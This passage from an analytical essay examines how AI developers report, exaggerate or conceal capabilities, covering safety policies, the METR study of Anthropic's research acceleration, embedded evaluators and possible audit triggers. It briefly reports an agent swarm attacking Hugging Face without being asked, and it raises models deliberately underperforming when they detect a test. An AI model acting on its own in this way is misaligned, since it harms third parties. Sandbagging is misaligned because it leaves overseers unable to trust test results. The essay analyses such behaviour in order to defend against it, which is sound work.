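The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law, but it wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plan and change it as needed. But if a company can be fined for breaking a strict promise and not for making a vague one, its lawyers will prefer the vague one.

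### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. Anthropic openly dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It offered regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals instead.

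Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. That could well be true, but it is also what one would expect a company to argue if it would lose customers by stopping. The rewrite reduced what Anthropic would have to do if a model turned out to be dangerous, though it didn't understate what any model could do. It came when Anthropic's models were much closer to the old limits than they had been in 2023.

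A company that must stop work when it reports a dangerous ability has a strong reason not to find one. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. If that declaration had obliged it to stop training, its staff would have been under great pressure to conclude the opposite. Strict consequences protect the public better when a company reports honestly, but they make honest reporting less likely. Softening the consequences would ease this problem but give up much of the protection. Having outsiders run the tests would ease it while keeping the consequences strict.

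### Why did OpenAI call Astra critical?

GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence against the simple view that companies play down what their AI can do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach its critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it placed Astra at the critical level and kept the full hacking capabilities from ordinary customers.

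OpenAI could have avoided this with nearly any of the methods described above, such as spending less on elicitation or arguing that Astra still needed some human guidance. Instead it accepted a delay and gave up some sales. The sacrifice was limited because ordinary subscribers could soon buy the safeguarded version, which was the product most of them wanted.

The label may also have helped to sell Astra. A bank that wants software to find flaws in its own systems will probably take "critical" as a recommendation. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that, until recently, developers usually limited access for commercial reasons and sold their most advanced models as premium products. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse by criminals when it offered Claude Mythos only to selected and vetted partners, but the result looks similar from outside, since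 a few customers get the strongest model first.

One way to tell the two motives apart is to look at which buyers the company refuses. A company concerned about misuse should refuse buyers who would pay well but can't show that they would use the model safely, and it should keep refusing them after a competitor releases something similar. A company that mainly wants publicity will tend to open access as soon as press coverage declines or a competitor catches up. Many companies will have both motives. Even counting the value of the publicity, OpenAI would probably have found it cheaper to call Astra "high" and advertise its benchmark scores.

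### Why suppression would be hard to see

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has deliberately lowered a test result to stay below a threshold. The closest cases involve disputed wording, a policy changed in public, and OpenAI's unpublished paper on levels of AGI, which it could have withheld for many other reasons.

The methods that exposed the French firms would mostly fail here. Garicano and colleagues had records for about 200,000 manufacturers, so a bulge at 49 employees was easy to see. There are only a few dozen frontier models, so three of them just below a threshold could easily be chance. Outsiders' estimates of training compute can also be wrong by a factor of two or more, far too imprecise to distinguish 9 × 10^24 operations from 1.1 × 10^25.

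An AI developer's test logs and internal messages can show whether it understated a result. If its engineers measured 85% in March and the company reported 70% in May, the logs would show the higher score. But the developer holds those records. Volkswagen's critics could obtain its cars and drive them, while an outsider who repeats a test on the public version of an AI system may meet safeguards that block the ability being tested.

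The lack of evidence should therefore change a reader's mind only slightly. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that at least one leading developer has deliberately understated a result, and a 20% chance that such a case would have become public by now, the absence of any public case lowers the first estimate to about 26%. An inspector with access to the logs might catch 80% of such cases, and a clean report from that inspector would lower the original 30% to about 8%.

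## Do hype and commercial interest make real warnings less credible?

A ministry that relies on developers to report dangerous abilities must also decide whether to believe the reports. There are two common reasons for doubt. For seventy years, AI researchers have made promises they couldn't keep, so people may have learned to ignore them even when they warn of danger. And a warning may be advertising, because a company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that it is powerful.

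The worry that AI warnings serve as advertising is hard to reconcile with the worry that hype makes people disbelieve them, since a warning works as advertising only if somebody believes it. They could both be right if investors take a warning as a sign that the technology is powerful while officials dismiss it as hype, but evidence for one worry isn't evidence for the other.

### After the promises failed

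In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the researchers had picked sentences that suited it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, or perhaps three.

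American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade, then asked a committee, known as ALPAC, to assess the results. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and it saw no prospect of a useful system soon. American funding almost stopped for more than ten years. In 1968, the field's professional society dropped "machine translation" from its name.

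ALPAC was largely right about the systems it examined, but funders overreacted. By 1970 the US Air Force was using a program called Systran to get the gist of Russian documents, and the European Commission bought a version in 1976.

Expert systems went through a similar cycle in the 1980s. An expert system applies rules that engineers write down after interviewing specialists, such as "if the customer orders this processor, add that cable". XCON, an expert system that checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, reportedly saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies rushed to build their own, and the Japanese and American governments started large research programmes. But somebody had to revise thousands of rules whenever the products changed, and the systems failed on cases that no rule covered. The market for the specialised computers that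 ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and the American military cut its AI funding soon afterwards. For years, many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and called their work "informatics" or "machine learning".

In 1984, two leading AI researchers, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, correctly warned colleagues that excitement about AI was out of control and that an "AI winter" would follow. They had little to gain from the warning, because their own field depended on that excitement.

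In both episodes, disappointed funders became too pessimistic about what AI could do. The episodes are weaker evidence about whether disappointment makes people ignore danger, because few people in 1966 or 1987 were publicly warning that AI was dangerous. The disappointment also evidently wore off, since investors later valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars.

### What tornado warnings can teach

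Weather researchers have better data on whether people stop listening, because tornado warnings are frequent and everyone soon finds out whether a tornado came. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

A warning that is usually wrong can still be very informative. Suppose the chance of a tornado in a county is normally 1 in 10,000 in any given hour. If warnings are right a quarter of the time, a warning means the chance is 2,500 times higher than usual. Anyone with a basement should shelter there, though people may not.

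Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer notice, which suggests that the weather service couldn't save lives simply by warning more readily. Simmons and Sutter had no data on behaviour, however, so they could only infer that people had stopped taking shelter.

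For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 residents by telephone within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. They estimated that if a county's false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident did anything in response were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter instead of doing nothing were about 39% lower.

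The residents didn't seem to know about the false alarms. Nearly 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true rate was above 50% in most areas. People in counties with more false alarms didn't report significantly more of them once other factors were taken into account. False alarms that people haven't noticed probably can't make them lose faith. Only 11% of the households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

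A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether residents took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods, which Trainor and colleagues cite, also found little or no effect.

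LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment, which is better for establishing cause. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. If they withheld salt and the roads froze, they paid a large penalty. People whose advice included more false alarms trusted it less, followed it less and made worse decisions, but a slightly lower false-alarm rate made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

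False alarms probably do weaken warnings, then, but less reliably than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

False alarms could weaken the response to AI warnings more than to tornado warnings. A family loses half an hour by sheltering in the basement, whereas slowing down an industry for a year would cost billions, so officials need more confidence in the warning before they act. AI companies also sell the technology they warn about, while the weather service has no such commercial interest. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and a few of these people thought forecasters lied. Someone who suspects that AI companies warn for money will see their mistaken warnings as the second kind. However, people's definitions didn't predict whether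 they took shelter.

The effect could also be smaller, because a broken promise about translation differs from a false alarm about danger. An official could reasonably think that AI companies exaggerate how useful their models are and still take a report of a break-in seriously. The weather studies can't settle this, because nobody has lived through dozens of AI warnings with clear outcomes.

### Criti-hype

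The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. For example, a company may claim that its software can control what people think. A critic who accepts the claim and calls the software a threat to democracy ends up advertising it. Vinsel mainly criticized academics and journalists who didn't check whether the technology worked. Others have since applied the idea to AI companies that issue the warnings themselves.

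Suspicion of a commercial motive is useful when it leads people to check a warning. It is much less useful for judging whether the warning is true, because people can profit from true warnings as well as false ones. A roofer who says your roof is leaking wants your money, but you can still check the attic. When nobody can check the claim directly, it helps to ask whether the warning was a costly signal.

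The critics' best example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version, saying that people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, and headlines called it too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size that had been public since August.

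OpenAI gave up very little by withholding GPT-2. It had no product to sell, and the decision brought far more publicity than an ordinary release. By August, two recent graduates had built their own version with about $50,000 of computing. A laboratory that thought the model was harmless could have withheld it too and received the same publicity, so the decision was very weak evidence of danger. OpenAI had, though, called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

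Someone who dismissed warnings about withheld models because of GPT-2 would have been wrong about Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted this model to selected organisations because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

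Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But even one complete attack shows that the model has the ability. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-guarded bank, or that a general release would have caused serious harm.

The restriction cost Anthropic more than GPT-2's had cost OpenAI, because Anthropic had millions of potential customers by then. But it also brought publicity, and Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve everybody anyway. Readers hardly need to guess how much each motive mattered, because they have the test by the institute, which doesn't profit from Anthropic's sales.

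At least one politician took the warning seriously. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, wrote that the announcement about Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support an AI safety bill, according to LawAI. Her Republican co-author had been trying for months to find a Democrat to sign on.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Anthropic issued its next big warning when it had much more to gain, because it was preparing to sell shares. In June, Stan (2026) had pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies published warnings, released new flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight.

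In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

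Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports that Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, called such appeals "self-serving". His post makes several arguments, and Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es ‘pura exageración y palabrería’* (2026) dates it to 13 September.

He wrote that companies need hype to sell shares, and that calling yourself so good that you might be dangerous is hype. The motive is real, but it can't explain why Amodei holds these views, because he was working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and the company had been warning about catastrophe for years. The share sale might explain the timing of his warning, but the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier might also explain it.

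OpenAI's behaviour also doesn't fit easily with Burry's explanation. Altman backed Amodei's call, but he also said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because the focus on safety made this an "ill-advised moment". If the warnings were mainly meant to sell shares, it was strange to postpone the sale. Burry suggested that the slowdown gave the companies an excuse for weakening growth as their listings were delayed. That is possible, but his theory is hard to test if it can explain both selling shares and postponing the sale.

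His argument about competition is better. Cheaper rivals were catching up, and an agreement to slow down would protect the companies in the lead. Alvaro Bedoya, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, also objected to letting large AI companies coordinate in ways that keep cheaper competitors out. Both objections are to the remedy, so the danger could still be real. A large dairy might be right that a disease is spreading among cattle and still propose tests that only large dairies can afford.

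Lenta.ru's *Страх перед темпами развития ИИ связали с саморекламой OpenAI и Anthropic* (2026) reports that Burry also claimed language models aren't AI and will never become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down. But agents built on language models attacked Hugging Face, so the models can do harm whether or not they count as AI. After Anthropic published its prospectus, Burry told a reader that the technology was improving and that the improvement had nothing to do with his bet against AI shares.

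That bet gives Burry a stake of his own. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic’s IPO Filing Changes Nothing* reports that he had swapped his earlier bets for put options, contracts that gain value when a share price falls. He had also called for markets to "tank hard" to prevent both companies' listings. By his own standard, his post was self-serving too, which is a reason to check his arguments rather than reject them.

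Outsiders have since given some support to Amodei's claim about acceleration. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) describes a November report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier, and that extra computing power couldn't explain the change. The report doesn't confirm his fear about the botnet.

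A company risks little by calling for everyone to slow down. Amodei also committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check Anthropic's safety practices and report incidents. That commitment is safe for a company that does what it says but potentially disastrous for one that doesn't, so it is a fairly credible signal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei said that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He also claimed that it had often given up revenue for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't. The training delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced at the end of November is better evidence than Amodei's general claim, because it has a date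 and a length.

Governments mostly rejected Amodei's proposal, but apparently not because earlier AI promises had failed. President Trump's objection was about losing a race. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes his answer that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times did question Amodei's motives, calling the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, but this objection concerned national power more than profit.

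### The researcher who left early

On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added that this was not a marketing stunt. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he meant what he said. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left with none. A record share sale was approaching, so staying two more months would probably have made him a lot of money. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited for the shares and then resigned just as publicly.

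He did keep shares in OpenAI, his former employer. His warning made those shares more valuable if talk of danger raises valuations, as Burry thinks, but less valuable if such talk leads to strict laws. In November he called the stake "blood money" but said that he liked money. A few days later, after people mocked him, he promised to give its full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard (2026), though a promise is weaker evidence than a completed donation.

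Coxon also told Mills that he feared what the pressure to race would do in future, but that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Someone inventing a scandal would be unlikely to volunteer that.

His claim about what AI researchers believe has some support from inside Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team and still worked there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A senior employee's statement that his company has no plan seems unlikely to be advertising.

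But a sacrifice shows only that the person is sincere. Léon Dostert may well have believed his 1954 prediction about machine translation. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and probably heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion independently.

### What makes a warning checkable

Coxon's warning includes a date, the end of the decade, but the word "could" makes it nearly impossible to refute. If everyone is alive in 2030, he can say that humanity was lucky while his critics say that he was wrong. Amodei's fear about a botnet has the same problem, because a swarm might be capable of taking over the internet by September 2027 without having done so.

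Both warnings would be easier to check if they specified an ability that evaluators could test safely. Amodei could have written, for example, that he saw a 40% chance that by September 2027 a group of agents with its safeguards switched off would take control of 1,000 computers on a simulated network with active defenders. He would also need to state how many attempts the agents get and how much computing power they can use, or the two sides would argue about the result.

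The probability also helps a ministry judge whether the risk is above the level at which it has decided to act, and the salt experiment suggests that people make better use of warnings that include one. It makes a false alarm less damaging too, because a forecaster who said 40% hasn't been proved wrong if the agents fail the test. But if the same forecaster gives twenty such warnings, about eight should come true. An outsider could count them, and would have reason to trust the forecaster less if only one did.

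Somebody other than the company should decide which evidence the public sees. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects evaluators embedded in a company to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows the practices it claims to. They could also check a warning by reading the test logs behind it. For the public to benefit, they would need the right to publish without the company's approval, which METR didn't have when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

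## Which milestones resist both exaggeration and concealment?

A milestone has to meet several requirements at once before a government or company can safely plan around it. For example, an evaluator who is free to publish isn't much help if the milestone is undefined or the developer can refuse to hand over the model.

### Five requirements

A milestone's definition has to be fixed before anyone knows the result. OpenAI decided what its rule on long-range autonomy meant after it had built GPT-5.3-Codex, and Brockman announced the AGI era without defining AGI. A complete definition covers the tasks, the pass mark, the number of attempts, the model version and the harness. A definition fixed early can still be a poor one, as with the University of Reading's 30% pass mark for the Turing test, which was too low.

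The people who check a result should have no stake in it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But developers currently choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who hopes to be invited back still has a stake in the result. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators.

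The tasks should be secret or newly written, because otherwise a model can score well by remembering answers. Testers should also report every attempt and its cost, so that readers can tell whether ten successes came from ten attempts or several hundred.

Finally, outsiders need a right to examine the developer's models, including those that only its staff use. Otherwise, the developer can stay silent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

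Evaluators have begun to write down such requirements. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. But a standard alone doesn't oblige a developer to give outside evaluators access.

### How the main types compare

| Type of milestone | Protection against inflation | Protection against suppression |
|---|---|---|
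| Marketing labels | Weak. Nobody can prove an undefined label false. | Weak. The company can simply avoid the word. |
| Developer-run benchmarks | Weak. The developer picks the harness and the best run. | Weak. The developer can skip the test or leave out the score. |
| Secret tests run by outsiders | Strong. Memorised answers don't help, and the tester sets the conditions. | Moderate. Outsiders can test a model on sale, but not one that the developer keeps to itself. |
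| Contract panels | Moderate. Experts can reject a false declaration, but their criteria may be secret. | Weak. Microsoft and OpenAI's panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. |
| Compute thresholds | Strong. Computing power is an input, so a large total is hard to pass off as ability. | Moderate. Computing leaves invoices and electricity bills, but a developer can leave some of it out of the count. |
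| Machine-checked proofs | Strong. The checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. | Weak. A company can keep a proof secret for as long as it likes. |
| Randomised trials with real users | Strong. Chance decides who uses the AI, so nobody can pick flattering cases. | Moderate. Outsiders can run a trial of a product on sale, but not of an unreleased model. |
| Evaluators working inside companies | Strong. They can see the failed runs as well as the advertised ones. | Moderate. They can find unreported results, but the company may limit what they see and publish. |

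A milestone can resist exaggeration without resisting concealment, or the reverse. A laboratory that could factor RSA-2048 numbers could prove it at once, but it could keep its method secret for two years. A developer that announces a training run of 10^27 operations has mainly shown that it can afford a lot of computing, which won't persuade a hospital that the model can diagnose cancer. A developer that wants to avoid regulation can undercount its training compute.

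Regulators could use compute to decide which models outsiders must test, and the test results to decide what happens next. Undercounting compute would matter less if the threshold were low. If leading models used ten times the threshold, their developers couldn't avoid testing by leaving out a fifth of the total.

Randomised trials are useful because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. That result applies to early-2025 tools, and newer tools have made the experiment harder to repeat. In a February update, METR (2026) described how developers in its new study chose which tasks to include. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much work without AI. If people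 leave out the tasks where AI helps them most, the trial will understate AI's value. METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most thorough outside look at a developer so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

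METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included 15 interviews. METR studied training records, staff surveys, headcount and the test scores of unreleased models. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so the study relies on Anthropic's own measurements.

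The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A common scale allows comparisons between models even when an old one fails all the hard tests and a new one passes all the easy ones. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, a rise of 19 points in the following year would be a 1.9-fold acceleration.

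METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the team settled on roughly double, but said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its pace doubled.

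METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research, but was very unsure of that number. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. For example, a programmer who finishes a day's work in an hour may still have to wait a week for a training run.

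In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at a doubling. METR read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

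METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

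Anthropic's public sentence agreed with its central estimate of 1.97, which was just below the threshold of 2 and which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. An estimate that close to a threshold looks a lot like a French firm with 49 employees, one short of the number that triggers extra regulation, but Anthropic itself gave METR the private version. The public report left out how close the estimate was and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. That omission is weak evidence of deliberate suppression, but it is a good example of why outsiders need access to internal documents. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had noted a smaller problem in Anthropic's February report, where the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

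The November study's main limit is that the public can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't tell which applied to any particular deletion.

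Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A government inspector could have insisted on finishing the check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and thinks Congress should want to see METR's full report of about 100 pages. If officials read the report in confidence, they could check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals.

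### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's embedded evaluators work under better terms than METR had for that study. On 15 October, Anthropic said that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can criticise in public. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish.

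Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic invited METR and could in principle end the arrangement after a damaging report. However, METR intends to publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings usually stay confidential.

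OpenAI has promised much the same but so far delivered less. In September, Altman said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

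Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approach Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

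Von Arx's objection is serious when the goal is to detect suppression. An engineer who writes "we got 85% last week, why does the draft say 70%?" will probably do so in a chat message, not a technical document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. Apollo at least has the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine, so readers should be able to tell a clean result from a restricted search.

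### Employees who speak up

If the engineer can't talk privately to an evaluator, the law may protect other ways of reporting concerns. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act.

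Whistleblower protections work best when the developer has broken a specific rule. Suppose a company tests a model, finds that it can do most office work and tells nobody. The company may have broken no law, so an employee who reveals the finding could be fired and successfully sued for disclosing confidential information. A duty to report named capabilities would help, because concealing one would then be a breach that staff could lawfully report.

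Financial rewards also encourage some disclosures more than others. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. An informant would have earned nothing from Delphia's $225,000 fine for exaggerating its AI. An employee could become rich by revealing that a company misled investors in a large share offering, but would get no comparable reward for revealing a danger to hospitals.

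### OpenAI's prediction-error measure

Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared measure of how advanced a model is. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has released data on its models' perplexity over time, and he called the release "an excellent sign". The measure suits base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as useful assistants.

To calculate perplexity, testers record the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

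perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

Suppose a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The values of −log₂ p are 1, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a value of 4 matches the uncertainty of choosing between four equally likely words each time.

Perplexity has no pass mark to dispute, and it can keep falling long after a model gets full marks in an exam. But a model that was trained on the test text will predict it unusually well. Testers could prevent this by using text written after training ended, such as next month's court judgments. They would also have to adjust for models dividing text into chunks of different sizes, for example by calculating the prediction error per character.

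Perplexity is less reliable against concealment. A developer could report the score of an older model, or of the assistant version of a new one, which often predicts ordinary text worse because of the training that makes it helpful. Two models could also start from the same base, with the same perplexity, and only one of them might later learn to break into computer networks. The measure would be useful to outside inspectors who could choose the model and the text, but it couldn't replace tests of what a model can do.

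### Betting on a declaration

Prediction markets pay people to forecast correctly, but that doesn't remove a company's bias when the bet is on what the company will announce. Polymarket, a betting site, has offered bets on whether OpenAI would announce that it had achieved AGI before a given date. Someone who bet "yes" would win even if the announcement was false, and would lose if OpenAI built AGI and said nothing.

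A bet on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025 was easy to settle, because the company made no such announcement. Brockman's remarks in September 2026 are much harder to classify. A "yes" bettor could quote "I think we're there", while a "no" bettor could point out that he was giving a personal opinion and that OpenAI's launch page never called Astra AGI. They would be disputing what counts as an announcement, and settling that would not show what Astra can do.

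When bettors dispute a result, Polymarket often relies on a vote by holders of a digital token called UMA, who may have placed bets on it themselves. In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States settled as "yes" although the countries hadn't signed one. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome contradicted its own clarification, but gave no refunds.

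The forecasting site Metaculus uses four tests to define AGI in its main question on the subject, including a long adversarial Turing test and the assembly of a model car, so the outcome doesn't depend on a developer's declaration. But a fixed definition helps only if somebody is willing to run the test, and one condition of the site's question on "weakly general AI" refers to the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest that last took place in 2019.

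### Rewriting a trigger

Suppose a ministry has a rule that says: "Outside audits become compulsory when a developer declares that it has achieved AGI." A developer can avoid the audits by never using the word. The ministry could replace the rule with this one:

*Audits become compulsory for a developer when one of its models completes at least half of 200 newly written office tasks. Each task takes an experienced professional about 20 hours, and the model must cost less than the professional. A public institute runs the model three times on each task, and the model completes a task if it succeeds at least twice. Professionals mark the work without knowing who or what produced it. The institute publishes every score and cost. Developers must submit each model above a set amount of training compute within two weeks of first using it internally. If a developer refuses, the audits begin at once.*

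The last sentence gives a developer with a weak model a reason to submit it, and prevents one with a strong model from avoiding the milestone by refusing. The institute should choose the harness, so that the developer can't lower the model's score by using a bad one. The institute should also read the training logs and ask staff how they use the model, in case the developer has trained it to do badly when it detects a test.

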